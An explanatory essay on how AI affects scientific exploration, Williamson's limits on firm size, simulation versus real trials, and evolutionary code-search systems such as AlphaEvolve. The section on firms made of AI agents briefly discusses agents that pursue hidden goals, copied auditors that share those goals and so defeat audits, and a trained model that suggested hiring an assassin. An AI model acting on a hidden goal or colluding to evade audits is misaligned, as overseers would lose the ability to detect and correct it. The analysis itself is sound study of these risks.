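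To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to map the papers, with those on similar subjects close together. They then measured how much of the map each sample of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than the others, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Scientists who followed up AI papers also engaged with one another 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

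This resembles the problem of the ten chemists, because each scientist gains from using AI even if the group ends up exploring less. But the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers less ground. That would happen only if scientists abandoned other topics to use AI. Papers that use any single tool, such as an electron microscope, might also cluster around the questions it suits. Most of the data come from older kinds of machine learning, with only a short period of language models at the end.

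AI can also draw researchers towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the structures of proteins, including many that nobody had determined by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold made the neglected proteins easier to study by supplying missing data. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had also moved towards these proteins.

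The effect may also depend on how capable the tool is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. In these models, limited AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there. They choose more novel questions only when AI can bridge larger gaps. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that AI's relationship to creativity also depends on how researchers use it.

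*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models AI as a fast instrument whose errors are highly correlated. In the model, adding some AI improves knowledge because the extra studies average out random errors. Adding too much makes knowledge worse, because extra studies cannot average out an error they all share. The best mix includes both AI and human researchers, with less AI in mature fields, which already have many studies.

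## Can one organization reproduce the benefits of a market inside itself?

A research funder can keep an unpopular approach alive by paying a few people to work on it. A large company could go further by buying dozens of small firms and letting them compete as they did before. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson asked why such a company can't "do everything that a collection of small firms can do and more". He answered that head office cannot credibly promise to leave the small firms alone, and that people work and invest differently because they know this.

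### The case for one big firm

Suppose two firms merge, and head office tells their managers to carry on as before. It steps in only when doing so brings a net gain, for instance by having them share a warehouse. Williamson called this selective intervention. At worst, head office never steps in, and the merged firm does as well as the two separate ones did. The same reasoning applies to every further merger, until a single firm runs the whole economy.

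Earlier economists had blamed the limits of managers' attention. Williamson himself once compared a large hierarchy to an experiment in which 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl gradually became a cat. He later rejected such explanations because head office can leave a decision with the people who made it before the merger.

Some mergers clearly make sense. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) retells the example of an oil well in a desert whose pipeline leads to a single refinery. The well and the refinery are worth little without each other, and no contract can cover everything that might happen, so each owner can hold out for better terms. A common owner can settle such disputes. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), treats such specialized equipment as a central reason for firms to make things they could buy.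 Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) reach a similar result in a formal model. A well on the coast can sell to any passing tanker, so it gains much less from a merger, but it is a puzzle why a merger should leave it worse off.

### Buying a supplier

Williamson's main example is a manufacturer that buys a parts supplier from its owner-manager, who stays on to run it. The manager sells parts to the parent at a price set by a formula and keeps the unit's profit. When circumstances change, the manager must follow the parent's orders or lose the job. In theory, the unit combines the incentives of a market with the flexibility of a hierarchy.

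The manager neglects the machines first. Suppose the manager can skip $100,000 of maintenance, which will reduce the machines' value by $300,000. An owner who skipped it would lose $200,000, but the manager gains $100,000 because the parent bears the loss in value.

The parent can also cheat the manager, because it controls the accounts. It can lower the price it pays for parts or charge the unit more for overheads. An independent supplier could refuse these terms and use its machines for other customers, but the manager no longer owns the machines. Even an honest parent can hardly prove that it hasn't adjusted the figures.

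The usual remedy is to pay the manager a salary and inspect the machines. This reduces both kinds of abuse, but it also weakens the reward for cutting costs or inventing something. Williamson thought it harmed innovation most. If one unit develops a very profitable process, other units will claim some of the credit, and their staff will resent the difference in pay. A head office usually gives in to such complaints, which an outside supplier can ignore.

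New England factories tried something similar around 1900. Contractors worked inside the factory, hired their own workers, and received a fixed price for each piece. The contractors neglected the equipment and often held back better methods until they had agreed on their next contract.

Companies have had similar trouble with whole businesses. In 1980 Tenneco, a conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought the oil explorer Houston Oil and Minerals. Tenneco agreed to run Houston as an independent subsidiary and offered its staff special pay. Long delays followed, and a Tenneco vice president said the company had to "ensure internal equity". By October 1981, Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers and 25 percent of its exploration staff, largely because independent producers offered them better terms, such as a share in any oil they found.

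If a supplier's managers are already on salaries, a merger changes less, but their promotions then depend partly on head office, so they have more reason to please it. Williamson also thought that firms tolerate failures that would make a customer go elsewhere, and that managers trade favours when deciding on investments. He admitted that economists understood these drawbacks of bureaucracy poorly, and his cases illustrate his claims but don't test them.

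### Why head office can't stay out

Crémer finds that in all the formal solutions to the puzzle, the owner can still act after setting the terms and cannot commit to acting as an outsider would. In older theories of contracts, the owner sets the terms and then does nothing more. The solutions differ over what the owner does afterwards.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the property-rights view, in which ownership matters because it determines what each side can do if negotiations fail. Suppose a supplier can spend $6 million on a new process that will be worth $10 million if the supplier and the buyer cooperate. They cannot contract for it in advance, so they bargain once it exists and split any gain from cooperating equally.

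| Who owns the machines | What the supplier could earn alone ($ million) | What it gets after bargaining ($ million) | Its profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Buyer | 0 | 5 | −1 |

The supplier develops the process only if it owns the machines. But the buyer, without ownership, then has less reason to make its own investments, so the best owner is the side whose investment matters more. The theory does not depend on anyone breaking a promise or falsifying an account.

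Michael Riordan emphasized information instead. An owner sees more of what goes on inside a unit, but can also manipulate the figures that determine the unit's reward. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts pointed to the costs of lobbying, which they called influence costs. Staff spend time trying to sway decisions, and managers make worse decisions as a result. A head office can't solve this by ignoring its staff, because they sometimes have information it should act on.

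Having an unselfish owner doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Crémer's models, an employee works hard partly to prove his or her ability. An owner who can observe that ability directly will keep a good employee after a bad result, so the employee has less reason to work hard. The soft budget constraint involves a similar failure of commitment, but in that case the backer cannot refuse to help.

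Still, many companies do delegate decisions, so restraint can't be strictly impossible. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, explains that a head office may keep its promises to protect its reputation. Suppose it could save an amount *S* by breaking a promise once, after which its staff would trust it less and produce *L* less every year, starting next year. At an interest rate *r*, keeping the promise pays if

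$$S < \frac{L}{r}.$$

If lost trust costs $1 million a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, breaking the promise pays only if it saves more than $10 million. The promise is therefore least reliable for the largest projects. Foss suggests that managers can also commit themselves not to interfere by announcing that policy or by choosing not to learn the details of each project.

In a later essay, *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, Foss (2006) objects that Williamson's followers assume courts enforce promises between firms well. Where courts are weak, a large firm may keep its word better than strangers do. According to *More on Selective Intervention*, by Notes from Strategy Scholar, Foss and his colleagues also studied 528 units of a European financial company and found that units carried out head office's strategy better in functions where staff saw head office intervene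 often. But units that head office often corrects may become better at carrying out a strategy and worse at finding a new one.

### Internal prices without an outside market

Another explanation for the limits of firms concerns knowledge rather than motives. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner who owned every factory could not tell which way of making something was cheapest, because machines and materials that nobody trades have no market prices. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers this argument to Williamson's for explaining why firms cannot grow without limit.

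Suppose a carmaker's battery division charges the assembly division $8,000 for a battery, while outside suppliers sell similar ones for $6,000. The carmaker can see that its division is inefficient. If it bought every battery maker in the world, it would have no outside price for comparison, and the $8,000 price would reflect only its own methods and accounting rules.

A firm could let several of its battery units bid against one another, which would reveal some differences in cost. Mises dismissed such arrangements as "playing market". The managers don't own the capital they are bidding with, and the owner can always overrule them. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge implies that the bids would also leave out what people outside the firm know.

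This explanation does not account for Tenneco's trouble at Houston, since the oil business had plenty of prices set outside the firm. It applies most strongly to a firm that owns nearly all of an industry, while Williamson's applies even to a firm that buys a single supplier.

### Oticon and Google

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon built one of the most thorough internal markets on record. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15 percent in 1979 to 7 percent in 1987. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished the departments at its headquarters and introduced what he called the spaghetti organization. Anyone could propose a project, employees chose which projects to join, and project leaders competed for staff and negotiated their pay. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved projects that fitted the business and promised a positive return within three years.

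The results were impressive at first. Oticon halved its development time and revived a design for an in-ear hearing aid that it had shelved years earlier. By 1993 it had introduced 15 new products, after introducing none in the last years of the old system. Its profit margin rose from 1.8 percent in 1991 to 12.8 percent in 1996, the year it launched the first fully digital hearing aid.

But the committee kept intervening in projects it had already approved. It stopped some and moved people off others, often because technology had changed or an idea had turned out badly. Kolind thought a flexible company needed these interventions. Many employees, who had heard that they were working in a free market, became frustrated. In 1995 they complained at a meeting called "Take shots at top management!" The next year, Oticon began to restore a more conventional structure, in which managers started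 most projects, appointed the leaders, and had a policy of not stopping projects they had approved.

Foss blames the interventions for much of this reversal, but he also considers other causes. Employees took on too much because nobody tracked how many projects each had joined. Some teams hid knowledge from rival teams, and some lobbied the committee. Foss thinks Oticon could have fixed the overcommitment with simple rules, and that the other problems were smaller. He relied mainly on other people's accounts of the company, plus two interviews, so he could not measure how much each cause contributed.

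*Untangling spaghetti*, an IMD business-school case, gives a different account, in which the system became fragmented and costly as Oticon grew, and a failed product and a new president led to a redesign. Kolind stayed until 1998, so a new president can't explain the changes of 1996. According to the case, the bottom-up approach lasted almost two decades, which suggests that this redesign came later and that much of Kolind's system survived the 1996 changes.

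The change did not obviously hurt the company. Revenue grew by about 18 percent a year from 1991 to 1996 and by about 20 percent a year over the next three years, although acquisitions may have contributed. Foss notes that most of the company's later products built on the 1996 hearing aid. The internal market may have been worthwhile for a few years even though it couldn't last.

Google has tried to incubate new businesses in a similar way. Klein reports that in 2010 it was letting "autonomous units" run like start-ups while it provided offices and legal services. Insiders doubted that this would last. In 2016, Google opened an incubator called Area 120, where employees could work full time on their own ideas. Google cancelled about half of Area 120's projects in 2022, when it was cutting costs and wanted more work on AI. It laid off most of the incubator's staff early the next year.

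Most independent start-ups also fail, so the cancellations alone do not show that the incubator was badly run. But several projects ended at once because one parent company had changed its priorities. A start-up that loses one investor can look for another, whereas these teams generally needed Google's permission to take their work elsewhere.

### Firms made of AI agents

Many of these problems arise because employees' interests differ from the firm's. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that the usual limits on firm size may be specific to humans. People tend to dislike work and can put only part of what they know into words. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle train them not to shirk. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of a single AI chief executive replacing all 30,000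 of Google's middle managers, with no conflict of interest between them.

AI agents also make markets cheaper to use, so firms won't necessarily grow. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when that costs less than arranging it through the market. Suppose coordinating a job costs $100 inside the firm and $120 outside. If AI agents cut the inside cost to $50 and the outside cost to $30, the firm should buy the service instead.

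*Going Headless?* (2026) predicts such a shift for companies that sell bundles of AI services to lawyers or accountants, because a customer's own agent can now assemble many of the parts. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that the customer may remain accountable for the result no matter who supplied it. In *The Headless Firm* (2026), the best structure also depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Hadfield and Koh describe a model with the opposite shift, where falling organization costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries.

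For a firm that did consist of AI agents, the causes of Williamson's problem would not all matter equally.

| Cause | Could the agents' design remove it? |
|---|---|
| Managers neglect machines they don't own | Yes, if the agents care about the firm's future as well as this year's profit |
| Head office manipulates a unit's accounts | Largely, if the agents don't work for a share of the profit |
| Units lobby for money and influence | Only if their goals are the same; agents with separate targets could still lobby |
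| Staff lose heart when head office overrules them | Yes, if their effort doesn't depend on a reward or on trust |
| One judgment decides which projects continue | Not through shared goals or better audits |
| Internal prices have no outside check | Not if the firm has absorbed the outside market |

The first four answers assume that the agents have the goals their owner intended. Hadfield and Koh compare training an agent to writing a contract, because no developer can specify the right reward for every situation. The agent may learn to pursue a different goal, and its owner may be unable to tell. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin.

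An auditor could therefore read every message an agent sends and still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. Copying agents makes this more dangerous. A dishonest human manager usually has some honest colleagues, and Williamson thought internal audits work well partly because such colleagues tell the auditors where to look. But if the managers and auditors are copies of one agent with a hidden goal, they may all share that goal.

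AI agents might also be able to make stronger promises than people can. Hadfield and Koh describe work in game theory on programs that read one another's code before they act. Such programs can cooperate even in a single encounter where each would gain by cheating, because each can see that the other will cooperate only if it does. A central agent could show its units a rule that prevents it from stopping certain projects. The promise would hold only until someone changed the rule, which human owners might still be able to do. The units would also need to be able to understand the rule, since reading the billions of numbers in a neural network does not reveal how it will behave.

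Even a central agent that shares its units' goals and never discourages them will stop any project it expects to lose money. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would earn $30 million if it succeeded. If the central agent puts the chance of success at 2 percent, it expects the project to earn $0.6 million and stops it. In a market, an independent firm with different experience might put the chance at 10 percent, expect $3 million, and fund the project with its own money.

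Making the units copies of the central agent wouldn't help because, as Hadfield and Koh warn, copies may make the same mistakes. The firm could instead train its agents on different evidence and give them budgets that the centre cannot withdraw. This would recreate part of what separate ownership provides, and the firm would have to choose in advance how much its agents should differ. That problem is more serious for a single agent with no rivals anywhere.

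Outside prices are easier to keep, as long as the firm still trades with others. If it absorbed all its suppliers, it could calculate internal prices from a detailed model of its own operations, but those prices would reflect only the methods and uses that the model included. It could also let its agents bid for resources. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), which considers competition between the modules of one AI system, points out that such competition takes computing power, and that with too many modules it takes more than the resulting information is worth. An internal market among AI agents would therefore have a limit on its useful size, even if every agent were honest.

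## How far can simulation replace trials in the world?

An agent that could simulate well enough would seldom have to build something that fails. A simulator is one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, and the more closely its predictions match real results, the more real trials it can replace.

### What an imperfect simulator is worth

Suppose an agent simulates *N* designs and builds the one with the highest predicted value. The true values have standard deviation *s*, and the predictions correlate with them at *r*, where 0 means the simulator is useless and 1 means it ranks designs perfectly. If both are normally distributed, a design whose prediction is *z* standard deviations above average has a true value that is, on average, *rsz* above average. The expected gain over building a design at random is therefore

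$$r \times s \times m(N),$$

where *m(N)* is again the expected largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

For 1,000 designs, *m* is about 3.24. The chemist's catalysts have an average yield of 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If *r* is 0.5, the catalyst that looks best in simulation should yield about 66 percent, which is what the chemist could expect from the best of about 12 real trials. If *r* is 0.2, it should yield about 56.5 percent, which is less than the chemist could expect from the best of three real trials.

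| Correlation *r* | Gain from 1,000 simulations, in units of *s* | Real trials worth the same | Gain from a million simulations, in units of *s* | Real trials worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | fewer than 3 | 0.97 | fewer than 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 12 | 2.43 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 130 | 3.89 | 12,000 |

Improving the simulation's predictions helps more than running more simulations. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.75 helps as much as increasing the number of simulations from a thousand to a million.

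The simulator will also tend to overestimate the yield of the winning design. If the predicted yields vary as widely as the true ones, it will predict about 82 percent for the catalyst that actually yields 66. The agent can correct for this by moving every prediction towards the average, but that doesn't change which catalyst comes first.

A mediocre simulator is a poor replacement for testing, but an agent can do much better by using it to choose a few designs to test. If the chemist simulates 1,000 catalysts at *r* = 0.5, makes the ten most promising and keeps the best, the expected yield is about 77 percent. The best of ten catalysts chosen at random would give 65 percent, and reaching 77 percent without a simulator would take about 160 real trials. Even at *r* = 0.2, testing the top ten does as well as about 30 random trials.

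### What limits the predictions

The simplest limit is that a simulator leaves things out. If it models everything it includes perfectly, *r* is the square root of the share of variation that those things explain. A simulator that accounts for a quarter of the variation has an *r* of 0.5, however fast the computer is. Reaching 0.9 would require accounting for 81 percent.

In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by less than a week, and so would the next tenfold improvement. This is less of a problem for designers who need only an average. An aircraft engineer has to know the total drag on a wing, but not where each swirl of air will be.

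Other people's reactions are harder to simulate. A shop can use last year's sales to estimate how many customers a price cut would attract, but the estimate will be wrong if a rival matches the cut. Adding the rival to the simulation helps only if the shop can predict what the rival will do, and that may depend on what the rival predicts the shop will do.

A simulator also ranks only the designs it can represent. A program that varies the shape of propeller blades might find an excellent propeller, but it will never produce a jet engine. Improving *r* would not help, because a jet engine isn't among the *N* designs.

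Finally, picking the design with the highest score can lead to objective hacking, because it favours designs the simulator overrates. Suppose *r* is 0.9 for ordinary designs, but one design in a hundred triggers a simulator fault that adds five standard deviations to its predicted score. The overall correlation falls only to about 0.81. But among 1,000 designs, about ten trigger the fault, and one of them almost always scores highest. The expected gain drops from 2.9*s* to 1.4*s*, even if these designs are no worse than the others.

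### Klein's fighter aircraft

Burton Klein, an economist at RAND, examined how well engineers could predict the results of military projects. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962), he drew on about fifty case studies, including studies of six fighter aircraft. Manufacturers had designed each fighter for a particular mission and around a particular engine. Four ended up with a different engine and three with different electronics. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe before they flew satisfactorily, and three had quite different roles from the ones their planners intended.

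Only one fighter ended up with both the technology and the role planned for it. Even that one mattered less than expected, partly because another fighter, originally meant for a different purpose, could already do the first one's job well. Engine choices were just as unpredictable in a larger group of 24 weapon systems, three of which kept the engine first chosen for them.

Knowing the underlying science did not prevent these surprises. The equations of aerodynamics describe the airflow through a jet engine's compressor, but engineers could use them to predict a design's performance only roughly. The principles behind airborne radar were well known by 1945, yet in 10 of the 12 radar programmes Klein examined, development cost several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Predictions were quite accurate in parts of nuclear technology, while work on new materials was almost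 entirely trial and error.

Scherer, who was at Harvard studying weapons projects, thought Klein exaggerated the uncertainty. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems caused less than 30 percent of the delays and extra costs. Contractors made optimistic estimates to sell their projects, and officials changed plans to get better performance. One fighter went through four engines, for example, but its planners had known from the start that it might use any of them.

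Klein replied that if officials had mainly been pursuing perfection, some weapons should have beaten their original targets, and very few did. The fighter the Air Force pushed hardest also needed the most changes. He added that a problem can look obvious afterwards without having been predictable. Neither man could settle the question with the data available, and Scherer's 30 percent was a judgment rather than a measurement. Scherer's objection still shows that a plan can fail because of problems that better simulation would not fix.

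Klein advised testing early. A preliminary model of a jet engine cost $5 million to $15 million and predicted the final performance much better than a design study could. Serious problems could still appear after a company had spent $150 million. But estimates for missiles and aircraft generally improved as work went on, so planners could start several projects and drop the worst before paying most of the cost.

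Simulations of airflow and structures are far better than they were in the 1950s, when engineers had very little computing power, but they still miss problems. Boeing based its KC-46 tanker on an existing airliner, but the cameras that crews use to guide the refuelling boom gave a poor picture in some lighting, and the company had to redesign the system.

### Where a computer can check the answer

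Fields differ in how much of a candidate's value a computer can judge.

| Field | What a computer can judge | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether each step of a formal proof is valid | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Aircraft | Much of the airflow and structural strength | Reliability, and how crews will use the aircraft |
| Proteins | Whether a design is likely to fold and bind | Whether it binds, and whether it is safe |
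| Consumer products | Cost and technical performance | Whether people will want it |
| Institutions | Some effects, if people behave as assumed | How people will respond |

Simulation works best in mathematics because a proof on a computer is the finished product rather than a prediction about one. No mathematician can check every result. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how mathematicians reduce this problem by writing proofs as code, which the proof assistant Lean then checks.

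On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) groups them into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

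*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. One paper proves for the first time that an entire strip of the region where zeros of the Riemann zeta function might lie contains none. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Most of the 372 results are general proofs, which no amount of checking individual cases could supply. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a search through many cases might find.

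When an exact checker is available, a failed attempt uses up only computing time, as it did for the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model produced no publishable result. The benefit is smaller where the checking is incomplete. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest might have problems. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

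People still have to do some of the judging. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must check that the statement matches the original problem. This is easy for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, as Leech and colleagues note. Before the model was used on these problems, mathematicians had also decided that most of them were worth solving. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports knowing of no direct practical use for the results but expects some once people understand the new ideas.

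### Evolved and computed proteins

A protein's value depends on how it behaves in a test tube or a body, which computers can predict only in part. In the early 1990s, the chemical engineer Frances Arnold wanted the enzyme subtilisin to work in an organic solvent that normally destroys most of its activity. She tried to redesign the enzyme by reasoning about its structure, and when that failed, she turned to directed evolution. Her laboratory copied the enzyme's gene with random errors, put the copies into bacteria, and tested the enzymes that the bacteria made. It then mutated the gene for the best enzyme and repeated the process. By the third generation, the laboratory had a version 256 times as active in the solvent as the original, with ten mutations that nobody could have chosen in advance.

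The variation was blind, but Arnold chose the goal and the test. Working in small steps kept the search manageable. Subtilisin has 275 positions, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids. A laboratory can test the 5,225 possible single changes, but there are about 13.6 million possible pairs of changes, and the number of possible complete sequences has 358 digits. But small steps can miss changes that help only in combination, and the method needs a starting protein that already does the job a little.

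Computed design can work without such a starting point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that a general-purpose model designed new proteins using reasoning and code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them, about 11 percent, bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19 percent on a partly different set of targets.

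Blind search would have succeeded far less often. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated in 2001 that about one random protein in 100 billion can bind the small molecule ATP. Binding a chosen protein is a different task, but the gap in success rates is so large that the models must have replaced an enormous number of trials.

Simulation did not replace the last few trials. At an 11 percent success rate, a laboratory needs to test about 20 designs to have a 90 percent chance of finding one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently. The number also depends heavily on the target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the five targets. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, a laboratory would need about seven designs for the easiest target and nearly 150 for the hardest to have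 the same 90 percent chance.

Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. oaoage notes that researchers still have to test whether the proteins avoid other targets, stay stable, have the intended biological effect and are safe. Some of these properties can be tested only in patients.

In a second experiment, the models redesigned the parts of existing antibody fragments that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 percent) bound. The much higher rate suggests that starting from a working example helps a lot. It also suggests that the two methods could be combined, with a computer proposing a protein that works a little and directed evolution improving it.

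### Products and institutions

Nobody can reliably simulate what people will want. Before Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it gave taste tests to nearly 200,000 people, and most preferred the new version. Customers were so angry at losing the old one that the company brought it back within three months. The tests measured taste accurately but left out people's attachment to the original.

Experts on a product do not predict users' reactions well either. Ronny Kohavi and colleagues, who ran online experiments at Microsoft, reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve, though each had seemed good enough to build. Software companies can tolerate this failure rate because they can show a change to a small share of users and withdraw it the next day.

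New institutions are harder to test, because a country can rarely try several at once and the results may take years to appear. In 1990, New Zealand sold radio frequencies in auctions where the highest bidder paid only the second-highest bid. Economic theory shows that this rule encourages people to bid what the licence is worth to them. But some licences attracted few serious bidders and the government had set no minimum price, so one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The theory was correct about how people should bid, but officials could not use it to predict who would take part. The government later changed the rules.

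### Do models catch up with innovation?

An optimist might reply that all these limits are temporary. Every real trial supplies data for the next model, so *r* should rise and the number of trials should fall. Despite chaos, weather forecasters have gained about a day of useful range per decade through better measurements and models and faster computers.

Pessimists argue that innovation changes what has to be modelled. Data on propeller aircraft, for example, are little help in modelling supersonic ones. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about policy in 1976, warning that relationships in past data may break down when a government acts on them, because people adjust to the new policy. Karl Popper argued more generally that the future depends partly on what people will discover, and that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

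The optimist is right about a settled field, where the possible designs stay much the same while the data accumulate. The pessimist's argument is strongest in a new field, where the potential gains may also be larger. Suppose the values of familiar designs have a standard deviation of 1, and a simulator's predictions correlate with those values at *r* = 0.8. Designs in a new field have the same average value and a standard deviation of 3, but the correlation is only 0.2.

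| What the agent does after simulating 1,000 designs | Expected gain, familiar field | Expected gain, new field |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the top design | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Builds the top ten and keeps the best | 3.1 | 6.1 |

An agent that builds only its top design should choose the familiar field, but one that can run ten real trials and discard the failures should choose the new field, even if designs there are worse on average by two or three units. The trials also supply data to improve the simulator. An agent that relies on simulation alone has no reason to enter the new field, so its predictions there never improve.

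## What have AI systems that evolve programs and agents shown?

Computer programs are easy to test directly by running them, so an AI system can write thousands of programs for one task, discard nearly all of them and build on the rest. Since 2023, systems that work this way have found new results in mathematics, and some have rewritten their own code. Unlike with an economy, researchers can also remove one part of the search, such as its store of earlier attempts, and start again from the same point to see what difference it makes.

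### One round of the search

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A person supplies a description of the task, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Here the evaluator is a short piece of code that rejects overlapping circles and circles outside the square, then adds up the radii. The search repeats four steps:

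1. The system draws a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as examples.
2. A language model receives these programs and their scores, and proposes a change to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
4. If the new program works and earns a place in the archive, the system stores it there.

The best-known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare its loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs are fit.

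The archive keeps the search from settling on one approach too early. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, describe an open-source system that does this in several ways. Much of the time it favours good parents without insisting on the best. If the archive holds *n* programs, the one with rank *k* becomes the parent with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{1/k}{1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n}.$$

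With four programs, the best has a 48 percent chance of being drawn and the worst 12 percent. At other times the system draws at random regardless of score, more often when progress stalls. It also runs several separate populations, called islands, which occasionally copy good programs to their neighbours. It sorts programs into groups by features such as running time and keeps the best in each group, so a fast program with a mediocre score can survive alongside a slow one that scores higher.

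### Why the proposals are partly sighted

Older evolutionary algorithms change programs at random. A language model is more likely to propose changes that help, because it has learned from a great deal of code and mathematics and its prompt includes programs that have already scored well. Kronfeldner would call this coupling, though it is far from complete because most proposals still don't help.

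Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how repeatable good proposals are. They collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems and picked 36 moments when a run set a new record. They then gave a language model the same prompt ten times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 percent of the record score, so the record did not depend entirely on one lucky change. But a program that reaches 76 percent of a record may be worse than the parent program it was meant to improve.

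The same study sorted every change by type. Adjustments to numbers were the most common, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. The models evidently could predict only roughly which kinds of change would help.

People can make the search less blind by putting hints in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, comes with a circle-packing prompt that includes hints such as putting larger circles in the middle. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the system three times with these hints and three times with a bare description. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

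### From novelty search to AlphaEvolve

Archives of this kind are older than language models. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. When they rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit, the search usually got stuck in a dead end near it and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. The search succeeded in 39 runs when they instead rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new. This method, called novelty search, worked because robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it.

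Searching for novelty alone works poorly when most new things are useless. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. Mouret and Clune, with Antoine Cully and Danesh Tarapore, used it to store about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few of the stored gaits and was walking again within two minutes. Many of the stored gaits were inferior on an intact robot, so a search that kept only the best gait overall would have discarded them.

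Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, used a language model in such a loop to evolve a single function inside a larger program. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. The largest set mathematicians had found contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

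AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and could evolve whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of a set of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

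Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Researchers have since used it on compilers and chip design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. That task suits the method because the evaluator can check that a program is correct and measure how long it takes to run.

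AI systems can also produce such results without an evolving population. Most of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt to a single agent. A strong enough model may do much of its trying and discarding within one long attempt, without an external archive.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish two ways for an AI agent to improve itself. It can change its language model or its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The four systems below change only the scaffold.

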